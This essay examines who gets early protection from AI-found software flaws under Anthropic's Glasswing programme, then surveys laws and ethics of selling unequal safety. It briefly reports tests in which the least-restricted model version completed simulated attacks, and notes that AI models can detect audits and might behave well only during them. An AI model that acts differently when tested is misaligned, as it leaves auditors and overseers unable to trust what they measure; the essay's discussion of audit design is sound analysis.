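Nearly all software contains flaws that nobody has noticed. Once an attacker can find a flaw, it endangers each user until the software's maintainers write a repair, called a patch, and that user installs it. Finding serious flaws used to take rare skill, so some lasted for decades. Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that Anthropic shared with selected organisations in April 2026, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

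Suppose a company needs three months to repair the flaws an AI model finds in its code, and attackers will have an equally good model in nine months. If the company gets the model today, it will finish repairs six months before the attackers get theirs. If it gets the model on the same day as the attackers, it will be exposed for up to three months. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

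People who find a flaw in other people's software usually report it privately and give the maintainers 90 days before publishing it. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws, because when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

Anthropic's public list of the flaws its models have found shows signs that other people are finding the same flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 on 8 September to 1,670 on 2 November. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the review, had warned that this would happen while Anthropic's findings sat waiting. It does no harm if the other finder is a friendly researcher, but a criminal would not report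 the flaw.

### How Anthropic chose whom to protect

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its early-access programme, on 7 April with eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. By late May, Anthropic and the members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, many from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare.

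To get the model, each new member had to be important to many other people and meet Anthropic's security requirements. Price played little part. The $100 million of usage credits, spread evenly over about 200 members, would come to $500,000 each. Once the credits ran out, members were to pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote, so a scan that read 200 million tokens and wrote 10 million would cost $6,250. Apple could easily have paid that, but in April no company could buy access without Anthropic's permission.

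From June, access also depended on the US government, which barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, a more restricted version for the public. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all customers, according to *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026). Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

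In October, Anthropic combined Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which gives security workers models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, all of which include Mythos models. Glasswing's existing members moved to the highest level.

| Level | Who can apply | What it is for | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
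| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks and checking flaws | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised attempts to break into systems, to test them | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations only, up to 25 users | The same for critical systems such as power grids | None; the US government helps review each application |

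OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet report in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that it also announced Project Daybreak in June, with partners who aim to "Patch the Planet". Kutler and Weldon quote International Monetary Fund analysts who thought OpenAI's restricted security model put more emphasis on equipping defenders quickly and at scale.

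### Is early defence for sale?

Anthropic first gave Glasswing to organisations it considered important, but it now sells part of what Glasswing offered. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), companies on its Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 since August 2026, and they pay according to use. They see the flaws and suggested repairs but cannot give the model other instructions. This access doesn't depend on whether Anthropic considers a company important. A company that pays can find its flaws sooner than a similar company that doesn't.

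Money also affects access to the verification programme, though less. Applicants need a paid plan, but an individual subscription is enough for the Defense level. Some of what Anthropic offers is free, such as its scans of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) describes both Anthropic's and OpenAI's defensive programmes as free of charge, but this is not true of the verification programme as it stands in December.

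The security requirements may keep out more organisations than the price does. From 15 December, even the lowest level requires phishing-resistant login. Anthropic has good reason to insist on this, since a criminal who broke into a member's account could use the model. But an organisation with nobody to set up such a login is likely to have other security weaknesses, so the rule excludes some of those that most need help.

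A small clinic that wants someone to test its defences by trying to break in will probably have to pay a specialist firm. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. The clinic would then be buying some of the protection that a large bank with its own testing team can get by applying directly.

### The argument over choosing

Smaller banks worried early on about being left out. The US Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve had called in the largest banks to discuss Mythos. In May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access. At the end of the month, according to Kutler and Weldon, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England said British banks still had not worked out how to get it. He argued that no country could deal with the risk alone because banks are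 so closely connected.

Countries with little influence over AI companies have more reason to worry. *(Don’t Let Them Be) Too Small To Save* (Ogden, 2026) argues that richer countries are at least repairing their systems, if sometimes badly, while the response in low- and middle-income countries is "materially indistinguishable from zero". This is an essayist's judgement, not a measurement, and it may underrate the June expansion, since Anthropic says most of the new members provide critical infrastructure to many more countries than the 15 or so where they are based.

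The independent software developer Simon Willison argued for restricting access on launch day, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), because releasing the model to everyone would have helped attackers as well as defenders. In May, Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

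Anthropic's later tests support this argument. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that Anthropic gave its models simulated attacks to carry out. Safeguards stopped the public version at the first request every time and stopped the Defense version in 46 of 50 trials. They never stopped the Red Team version, which completed 34 of 50, as many as a model with no safeguards. An open release without safeguards would have given anyone that ability.

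This is a good reason to restrict direct use of the model, but a weaker one to withhold its results. If customers can scan only their own code and receive only a list of flaws and repairs, a small bank can get the same scan as a large one without getting a tool for attacking others. Anthropic began offering this more than four months after launching Glasswing, starting with Enterprise customers. Banks that can't afford scans would still need a way to get them, and someone to act on the results.

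### Do the repairs reach everyone?

Defenders of Glasswing also argue that selected members protect everyone else. When Mozilla repaired 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in its Firefox browser, anyone who installed the new version benefited. Unlike the protection from hidden car trackers, this protection works even when attackers know who has it.

Most of the eleven launch partners make products that other organisations use. JPMorganChase is an exception. Its repairs may help other banks by making a financial crisis less likely, but they don't fix the code that a small bank runs. A good selection rule would therefore consider how widely software is used rather than how large an organisation is. Anthropic partly followed such a rule by scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, because so much other software depends on them.

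The public record of repairs is disappointing so far. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them. In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) described a review by VulnCheck that counted 217 flaws of all kinds marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, or about one repair for every 23 reports.

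The true figure is probably better than VulnCheck's, which relied on a narrower label. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, compared VulnCheck's review with Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had released fixes for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or about one in eight. Most of the individual numbers in the two sources matched, but KIberblick notes that VulnCheck sells data about flaws, which may explain the review's harsh tone.

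Many of the reports were also recent, but that explains only part of the shortfall. Anthropic had already listed 2,736 findings by 8 September, including some mistakes and duplicates. Even if all 629 repairs were for flaws on that list, maintainers had repaired only 23 per cent of it by November.

Neither count includes the flaws that Glasswing's members fixed in their own software. In a survey that only some members answered, they reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but Todd notes that fewer than half disclosed how many they had patched. The largest benefit to outsiders may therefore be in products such as browsers and operating systems, where nobody has published a total number of fixes.

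Organisations with paid staff seem to repair their own code much faster than volunteers repair open-source projects. Enterprise customers used Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks after its release. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Some of these may have been small problems that took minutes to fix, so the totals don't allow a fair comparison. Still, Anthropic seems to have been among the first organisations that its own model protected.

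### Volunteers at the end of the queue

Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and by May some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly so they had time to write fixes. Anthropic's reviewers had a backlog too. By October its models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in important projects, of which people had checked only about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Whoever chooses which of the remaining 23,000 or so to check first is, in effect, choosing which projects' users become safer first.

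Anthropic offered projects free scans and let maintainers check the results themselves. Maintainers who join get reports sooner but have to deal with more mistakes. Of 34 published reports about curl, a tool that many other programs use to transfer data, its maintainers rejected 19, rated six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. If each rejected report took two hours to rule out, the 19 would have taken most of a working week.

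Careful checking might get more flaws repaired than faster reporting. KIberblick's publisher runs its own AI search for flaws in open-source software and checks each one before reporting it. It says maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 flaws it reported. The programme is tiny and the figure is self-reported, but the result suggests that maintainers will act on reports that don't waste their time.

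AI can both find software flaws and write repairs, but an organisation may still need skilled engineers to use those repairs safely. Mierczuk and colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic models, in the versions available to approved security workers, to repair six serious flaws. The models often closed only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or changed how the program behaved. Two organisations with the same access to AI could therefore get very different protection if only one has somebody who can spot a bad repair.

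A patch doesn't protect a company until the company installs it. Anthropic used to wait 45 days after a patch came out before publishing full details of the flaw, and it will now wait 30. A company that takes 40 days to install updates would previously have finished five days before the details appeared, but will now remain unpatched for ten days after they appear. The change may be right overall, since attackers can increasingly find flaws without the details, but it puts companies that update slowly at greater risk.

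### Who was hit in autumn 2026

Attacks by people using AI agents rose sharply from September. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven a day in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of the breaches probably involved AI. The total doesn't show whether small organisations suffered more than large ones.

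Ogden reported in December that an attack on Ghana's financial system led the central bank to limit withdrawals. Banks in richer countries had outages too, but many happened because staff made mistakes while rushing to install repairs. Those repairs should leave the banks safer, though a customer who can't withdraw money may not care what caused the outage.

The attack does not show that earlier access to Mythos would have kept Ghana's banks safe. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that the attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access. Restricting the best models had not kept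 attackers from using AI, though it may have kept them from doing more harm.

Attackers also made little known use of the flaws that Anthropic's models discovered. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had used two. The number may be low partly because maintainers repaired some flaws before anyone could use them. It also excludes flaws that Anthropic has not yet published and attacks that nobody has noticed. But together with the British finding, it suggests that most victims that autumn needed ordinary security more than they needed an unreleased model.

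### Too small to defend themselves

Ordinary security means installing updates promptly, protecting logins and keeping records that show when something has gone wrong. A company doesn't need Anthropic's permission to do any of this, but it does need someone to do the work. Suppose a security specialist costs $100,000 a year. That is $10 per employee for a company with 10,000 employees and $5,000 per employee for a company with 20. The small company will probably do without one, even if it knows the risk.

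Akshay Joshi, who heads the World Economic Forum's cybersecurity centre, describes a widening security gap between large and small organisations, and between regions, and links it to shortages of skilled staff (Zorz, 2026, *Geopolitics and the cyber resilience gap belong in your threat model*). Free access to a model would not close this gap by itself, because a small organisation might have nobody to read the results. Anthropic has offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states and to large infrastructure operators. That combination is closer to what small organisations need, but they are harder to reach individually.

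Small lenders' weak security can also endanger better-defended organisations. Many rural lenders hold accounts at larger banks, and Ogden warns that an attack on a small lender could spread to the institutions it is connected to. Large banks therefore have a selfish reason to help pay for small lenders' security, just as London's insurers had a selfish reason to fight fires in uninsured houses.

Better defences at large organisations may not push attackers towards small ones, because cheap AI can let attackers target both. Ogden reports that attacks are increasing in every region and expects everyone to face them. If so, weakening large banks' defences would not help small banks.

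The cheapest way to protect a small bank may be through its software supplier. If 300 small banks use the same accounting system, one scan of that system could find flaws that endanger all of them, and the supplier's engineers could fix those flaws. Each bank would still have to install the fixes, unless the supplier ran the software for its customers and could update them all at once. Many of Glasswing's June members supplied shared software of this kind, though not necessarily to banks.

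## Which laws limit the sale of unequal safety, and what could be added?

No law required Anthropic to protect small banks as early as large ones. Companies can generally sell a safer product to people who pay more, and American discrimination law covers race, sex, religion and similar categories, but not ability to pay. Narrower rules limit unequal safety by governing how a machine may weigh one person against another, who can claim compensation after an injury and what equipment a product must have.

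### May a car put one person above another?

Germany has an unusually explicit rule. In 2016 its transport minister appointed 14 people, led by a former constitutional court judge, to write ethical guidelines for self-driving cars. One of them sat on the board of Daimler. Shortly after the group first met, a Mercedes manager at Daimler spoke about saving "the one in the car".

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. In accidents that a car can't avoid, the ninth prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It also forbids offsetting one victim against another, though under the rule general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Finally, it bars people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing "non-involved parties".

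Part of this became law in 2021, when Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular service. The federal government had proposed the change in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*. Under section 1e, a vehicle's accident-avoidance system must be designed to prevent and reduce harm, and must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weight those lives by personal characteristics.

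Being a passenger is probably not a personal characteristic in this sense, because people stop being passengers when they get out of the car but keep their age and sex. The commission also discussed passengers separately, which it would hardly have needed to do if its ban on personal features already covered them. It thought that nobody should have to die for others just because they were using a car, but it kept its rule against sacrificing people who are not involved, which has no equivalent in Section 1e.

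A subscription is a harder case. A taxi company that protected its premium customers better than its standard ones would be relying on a status that stays with a person from trip to trip. A German court might call that status a personal characteristic, but the commission's examples are all features of a person's body or mind.

The ban on weighting applies only when the car must endanger somebody's life, so it has little to do with how much room a car gives a cyclist on an ordinary trip. The commission's reasoning is more useful for ordinary trips than its rule. The commission compared programming a car to reduce casualties with compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it harms a few people. It thought such programming could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

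In the earlier example, an average human driver exposed a passenger and a cyclist to a risk of 10 in a million each. A car that passes close to the cyclist cuts the passenger's risk to 1 (by 90 per cent) and the cyclist's to 5 (by 50 per cent). A car that leaves more room cuts both risks to 2 (by 80 per cent), and only this car meets the commission's condition.

### European recommendations and British principles

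*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by 14 experts advising the European Commission, recommends that manufacturers ensure that, in ordinary driving, their vehicles put no category of road user, such as cyclists or pedestrians, in more danger than conventional driving does. Each new model or software update would have to meet this condition by itself, so a company couldn't use a good average to hide an update that made its vehicles more dangerous.

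The close pass meets that condition, because it halves the cyclist's risk. But the experts suggested also using self-driving cars to reduce existing inequalities. If cyclists' share of road deaths is much larger than their share of time on the road, regulators could require cars to slow down near them or give them more space, as long as total harm to other road users did not rise. The experts also said that comfort and efficiency could not justify breaking traffic rules. That would rule out selling a ride that exceeds the speed limit, but not one that overtakes sooner.

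No company has to follow these recommendations, but Britain is writing principles with legal force. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government's draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the standard at that level. This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

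Under the draft, vehicles should try to minimise risk to their occupants and other road users, while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". They should take particular care around people such as pedestrians, cyclists and children. The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final principles before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

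Whether the close pass would be acceptable in Britain depends on which driver it is compared with. Compared with an average driver, it lowers the cyclist's risk, so there is no increase that could be disproportionate. But if a careful driver would expose the cyclist to a risk of only 4 in a million, the close pass raises that risk by a quarter.

The draft principles also require vehicles to follow the Highway Code, under which drivers should leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 miles an hour. This simpler rule may protect the cyclist better. An inspector can measure the distance without knowing anything about the weights in the car's software.

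### Bystanders, buyers and optional extras

In April 1962, sparks flew from under Sandra Elmore's nearly new car, which swerved across a California road and hit another vehicle. An engineer testified that the drive shaft had come loose. By the time her case reached the California Supreme Court, manufacturers were strictly liable for defective products, but it was unclear whether that liability covered injuries to people who had neither bought nor used the product.

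In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969), the California Supreme Court held that bystanders have the same right as buyers to sue over a defective product. "If anything, bystanders should be entitled to greater protection than the consumer or user," the judges wrote, because buyers can inspect a car and choose a reputable maker, while a bystander usually can't do either. This reasoning fits a cyclist near a self-driving car well. But the court did not give bystanders a stronger right than buyers, and they still have to prove a defect, which is harder when planning software works as its designers intended than when a drive shaft breaks.

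New York's courts let a buyer's decision to decline a safety feature count against someone else who is injured. A school bus company there turned down an optional reversing alarm for its buses because it feared neighbours would complain about the noise. One of its drivers then reversed into a colleague, who sued the manufacturer.

The state's highest court sided with the manufacturer in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses, Inc* (1999). A seller can escape strict liability for leaving out an optional safety feature if three conditions hold:

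- The buyer knows the product thoroughly and knows that the feature is available.
- The product is reasonably safe without the feature in some normal uses.
- The buyer is in a position to weigh the feature's benefits and risks for the use it has in mind.

The judges drew on earlier cases, including one about an experienced motorcycle racer who was hurt on a motorcycle without optional crash bars. The exception makes sense there because the rider who went without the crash bars was the one who got hurt, but the injured bus driver had not chosen to go without protection.

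In a later case, the victim was even further removed from the purchase. Elias Fasolas rented a small earth-moving loader and died when a tree entered its open cab. The rental company had paid about $22,000 for the loader but had not bought a door kit, which cost $800 to $1,000. A jury awarded $1 million against the rental company, the manufacturer and the distributor.

The New York Court of Appeals, in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.* (2019), ordered a new trial for the manufacturer and distributor. It held that they could try to use the exception even though the buyer was a rental company whose own staff were not at risk. The majority noted that the loader had 150 possible attachments, and that supplying every safety device for all of them could make it too expensive for occasional users. The dissenting judge replied that the renter was best placed to weigh the danger, and that nobody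 had shown he knew about the kit. The dissent's argument seems better if the aim is to respect an informed choice.

The exception has limits. In 2021 a New York appeal court revived a claim over a truck without a reversing alarm because the buyer testified that he had not known he could get one (New York Appellate Digest, *The Defective-Design Cause of Action Against the Sellers of a Truck*, 2021).

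An AI company could use the exception more easily against people harmed by a business customer's AI than against its own free users. Suppose a manufacturer offers better pedestrian detection for its delivery robots, and an experienced delivery company declines it. The manufacturer has a good defence if the robots normally work in a closed warehouse, but if they spend all day on crowded pavements, it will struggle to show that they were reasonably safe without the feature. The exception is harder to apply to someone who uses a free chatbot during a psychotic episode, because that person is not making a knowledgeable buyer's decision about an upgrade.

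### Europe's new rules for defective software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will give injured people in the European Union stronger rights. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Product Law Perspective (2026) explains that older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. This exception could matter a great deal because AI companies update their products so often.

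People can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the destruction of personal data. They don't have to be customers, so a cyclist has the same right as a passenger. Commercial products count even if they are free, so a chatbot's free users can claim on the same terms as its subscribers. The company can't use its terms of service to remove this right.

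The free version can still legally be less safe than the paid one. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and a court may not call it defective solely because a better one exists. If a free chatbot misses an emergency that the paid one would have caught, the victim has to show that the free one fell short of that standard. The paid version might help to show what was possible, but it would not be enough to prove a defect.

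The directive is stricter about updates. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product, but not if the defect comes from the lack of a software update that was needed for safety and within its control. A carmaker that sent an essential braking fix only to subscribers therefore could not defend itself by showing that all its cars were safe when sold.

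Victims will also find it easier to get evidence. An injured cyclist can't read a car's cost function, but if the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. The court will presume that the car was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the cyclist shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut this presumption.

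Businesses get much less from these rules. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and they can't claim for data used professionally, so a company can't claim for records it lost to hackers. Claims are also mainly against manufacturers, so a claim against a clinic that used another company's AI to sort its patients would usually fall under national law.

### Making every victim cost the same

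The directive requires compensation for all of a victim's financial losses, so a banker's family can still receive more than a cleaner's. The incentive to take less care around people with low incomes therefore remains.

California has removed part of the difference in awards. Since 2020, the California Legislature's *CA SB41* has barred courts from reducing awards for lost earnings "based on race, ethnicity, or gender". *California Bars the Calculation of Tort Damages Based on Race* (Engstrom and Rabin, 2019) describes it as the first law of its kind. If a table predicts lifetime earnings of $2 million for a boy and $1.5 million for a girl with the same injury, a court can no longer award the girl less for that reason.

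The law covers only damages for lost earnings, and it doesn't mention income. An economist can still predict that a cleaner's daughter will earn less than a banker's because her parents had less schooling.

A legislature could go further by making every death cost the company the same, without changing what families receive. If the total were set at the US transport department's figure of $14.2 million, a company that owed the banker's family $6 million would pay another $8.2 million into a public fund, and one that owed the cleaner's family $2 million would pay in $12.2 million. The company would then have no financial reason to prefer one street to the other. But such large payments could bankrupt small companies or keep useful products off the market, even when a company had taken reasonable care.

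### How some paid extras became standard

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors that measured the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. Boeing meant every MAX to have an alert that warned pilots when the sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional display of the sensor readings, so it didn't work on about four-fifths of the fleet.

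Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020. By then, two of the aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Neither aircraft had a working alert, and in both crashes a faulty sensor reading led automatic flight software to push the nose down repeatedly.

Nobody knows how many of those people the alert would have saved. The worse flaw was that the flight software relied on one sensor at a time. But Indonesian investigators found that the missing alert made it harder for mechanics to identify the faulty sensor after the same aircraft had trouble on its previous flight. Boeing made the alert standard after the crashes and offered the display at no extra charge, and American regulators required a working alert before the MAX could fly again.

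In 2019 Senator Edward Markey introduced the Safety Is Not for Sale Act, which would have required aircraft manufacturers to provide optional safety equipment at no extra charge. It did not pass. Manufacturers could have complied by including the equipment and raising the price of every aircraft, which would at least have protected passengers who did not know what their airline had bought. Manufacturers could also have stopped developing safety features that they could not charge extra for.

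Microsoft stopped charging extra for a security feature after a break-in. In 2023, Chinese hackers read email belonging to about 25 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The State Department noticed because it paid for a more expensive Microsoft plan, whose logs recorded who had opened which messages. It told Microsoft, which then found other victims, so the department's payment also helped organisations that had not bought the logs.

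At list prices, the plan with those logs cost $57 per user a month and the one below it $36. An organisation with 1,000 staff would have paid $252,000 more a year for the more expensive plan, which also included other features. Within weeks of disclosing the break-in, Microsoft agreed to add many of the same logs to cheaper plans at no extra cost. Charging for the logs was embarrassing because customers needed them partly to deal with weaknesses in Microsoft's own systems.

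Automatic emergency braking became standard more slowly and with less controversy. Carmakers first sold it mainly on expensive models or in optional packages. In 2016, 20 companies that made nearly all the cars sold in America promised to make it standard by September 2022. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety expected the promise to achieve this three years sooner than regulation would, preventing 12,000 injuries in that time. But the promise mainly covered collisions with other vehicles and didn't require the brakes to detect pedestrians.

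In 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued a stricter rule that does require this, in darkness as well as daylight, and gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of about $354 million, or roughly $23 a vehicle. That is about $1 million for each life saved, without counting the injuries prevented. The carmakers' trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, arguing that it was impractical, which put the standard and the deadline in doubt.

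### A floor under every price

A safety floor, a minimum level of protection that every version must give, would extend this approach to AI. A regulator might require every version of a health chatbot to recognise at least 95 per cent of the emergencies in a test. The regulator would open ordinary accounts on each plan, send the same messages from each account and repeat the test after major updates. It would have to keep the messages secret and replace them often, or companies could train their models to pass.

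A minimum safety standard targets cheap products that are dangerously bad. It allows products to differ in safety by any amount above the minimum, and it doesn't stop them from shifting harm onto bystanders unless it also sets a minimum for bystanders' safety, such as the 1.5 metres of space for cyclists.

The main objection to the floor is its cost. Suppose a chatbot has 850 million users who don't pay and 50 million who do. If a better safeguard costs 20 cents a year for each non-paying user, the total is $170 million a year, or $3.40 per subscriber. If meeting the floor requires a much larger model that costs $5 a year for each non-paying user, the total is $4.25 billion, or $85 per subscriber. The company might then close the free version or make it refuse all medical questions, which would leave some people with no help.

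Higher prices can also cause deaths by slowing the adoption of a safer product. Suppose self-driving cars prevent 100 deaths a year, and a stricter safety floor would raise this to 110 with the same number of cars. If the extra cost reduced the number of cars by 15 per cent, they would prevent only about 94. The stricter floor would save lives overall only if it reduced the number of cars by less than about 9 per cent. An extra $23 for automatic braking is unlikely to put off many buyers, so regulators would do best to start with safeguards that are similarly cheap to copy.

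### Keeping payment out of safety decisions

A law could also forbid AI systems from considering payment when deciding whose safety comes first. Under such a law, a self-driving taxi could not protect premium passengers better than standard ones, and a delivery drone could not avoid subscribers' homes by flying over their neighbours'. Inspectors would examine the data the system receives, its cost function and the deployer's instructions. They would also have to look for substitutes for payment data, such as home addresses, because AI agents can work out how rich someone is from a few emails.

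This ban targets deliberate ranking. It would not improve a weak free model or stop a car from favouring all its passengers equally over cyclists. To prevent that, the law would have to require equal weight for everyone's risk. Many people say they would not buy a car under such a rule, though simulations suggest the rule would add little to passengers' risk in ordinary traffic.

The strongest objection is that charging for protection is sometimes legitimate. A security company can't guard every network, so it guards its customers' networks. The law would have to let companies decide whom to serve while forbidding them to put other people in greater danger. Giving subscribers priority in a queue for human doctors is hard to classify, because it harms free users unless the subscribers' fees pay for extra doctors.

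### Audits that change only the payment

Fair-housing groups in the United States have long sent pairs of testers, similar except for their race, to ask about the same flat. An auditor could test AI products in the same way, with accounts that differ only in whether the customer pays. The accounts would have to be real, because a company may run a different model for each plan. The audit could detect a preference for paying customers or a weaker free model, but telling them apart would take further tests.

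The auditor could test a taxi company by ordering the same ride at two prices on a test track and measuring how close each car came to a dummy cyclist. If the distances were equal, the company would pass the audit, even if its cars always put passengers' safety ahead of cyclists'. The auditor would have to vary who was at risk, rather than the price of the ride, to detect that preference.

Companies might also design products to behave well only during audits. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution during it. AI models can sometimes detect tests too, so auditors would need to use accounts with ordinary histories and make realistic requests. Good audits are expensive, and small companies would find them hardest to afford. A regulator could require audits only for products with many users or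 a high risk of serious injury.

### Publishing who gets hurt

A law could require companies to publish how often their products harm people on each plan, and how often they harm bystanders. These figures could reveal unequal protection, including gaps that nobody intended. Britain already plans to publish a yearly report on self-driving vehicles, and that report could show results for passengers, cyclists and pedestrians separately. Independent auditors could check companies' figures against police, hospital and insurance records.

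These figures could mislead readers unless companies published the number of emergencies as well as the number of failures. Suppose a health chatbot fails to recognise 10 emergencies among 2 million subscribers and 340 among 34 million free users. That is 5 failures per million subscribers and 10 per million free users, but if free users have twice as many emergencies per person, both versions miss the same share of them. Somebody would also have to find the emergencies that the chatbot never recognised.

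Harmed bystanders are even harder to count, because they may not know that an AI system was involved. A company that searched carefully for harm could look worse than one that didn't, unless the law set the same reporting rules for both. Bad publicity might then put people off a product that was safer than what they used before, so the figures should compare the product with human drivers or with having no chatbot.

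### Compulsory insurance

Many countries already require drivers to have insurance for the harm they do to others. Germany's 2021 law extended this to people who remotely supervise driverless vehicles. A similar requirement for delivery robots and other dangerous AI systems would help victims when the company responsible can't pay. Regulators could enforce it fairly easily by refusing to register robots without proof of insurance, but software that anyone can download would be much harder to control.

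In the earlier example, a bankrupt delivery company left the cleaner's family with about $286,000 of a $2 million award. With $6 million of compulsory cover, the family would receive the full amount.

But compulsory insurance would not make the two streets equally safe. The banker's family would now receive its full $6 million, three times as much as the cleaner's, and an insurer that set premiums by expected claims would pass that difference on to the company. Regulators could prevent this by requiring insurers to base premiums on the number and severity of injuries rather than victims' earnings.

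Insurance may also be hard to buy. If each trip had a one-in-a-million chance of a death, a company that made 100,000 trips a year along the cleaner's street would face expected claims of $200,000 a year, before the insurer added its own costs. Premiums that high could put a small company out of business, and many insurers are excluding AI from their ordinary policies. A government could require insurers to share the customers that none of them wants to cover, as many American states do for high-risk drivers, but safer companies' customers would then pay part of the cost.

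## Is unequal protection unjust?

A company can meet the legal minimum for safety and still protect its subscribers better than its free users. Suppose the law requires health chatbots to recognise at least 80 per cent of medical emergencies, and a company's free version recognises 85 per cent while its paid version recognises 95 per cent. The free version would miss 150 of every 1,000 emergencies, compared with 50 for the paid version.

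### Why some goods should not follow income

The economist James Tobin gave one reason to object in "On Limiting the Domain of Inequality" (1970). Tobin accepted a good deal of inequality because unequal pay gives people a reason to work. But people would still have that reason if extra money bought only luxuries, so a society can share the necessities of life, health and citizenship more equally than income. If a safeguard that recognises emergencies is a necessity of health, an AI company should give everyone the same safeguard and charge for something else, such as faster answers.

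Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that how a society should distribute a good depends on how it understands that good. Prizes should go to people who deserve them and protection to people who need it, so money should decide neither. Walzer called sales that a society forbids for this kind of reason "blocked exchanges", for example the sale of votes or court verdicts. A community owes all its members basic police protection, but a shopkeeper may still hire a night watchman for extra protection. By the same reasoning, the company may sell a better chatbot if free users already get what the community owes them. But chatbots are so new that some people treat them as doctors and others as toys, so it is hard to settle whether free users get what they are owed.

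Sandel (1998), in *What Money Can't Buy*, distinguishes two objections to selling things. The first is that poverty can make a sale involuntary, as when a peasant sells a kidney to feed a starving family. This objection disappears if nobody is that poor. The second is that putting a price on a good can corrupt it, even if everyone is equally rich. A free user who can't afford the better chatbot has a complaint related to the first objection. The second would apply if people came to think that someone who notices an emergency should check for a subscription before helping.

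The philosopher Debra Satz doubts that corruption explains much. In Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, Satz compares kidney sales with a 60-person transplant chain in which people traded kidneys on behalf of relatives and friends. Many people who dislike the sales accept the chain, because a rich patient can't buy a place in it. The chatbot example supports Satz's view. If everyone had the same income and paid a dollar a year for emergency detection, few people would think the payment degraded anything.

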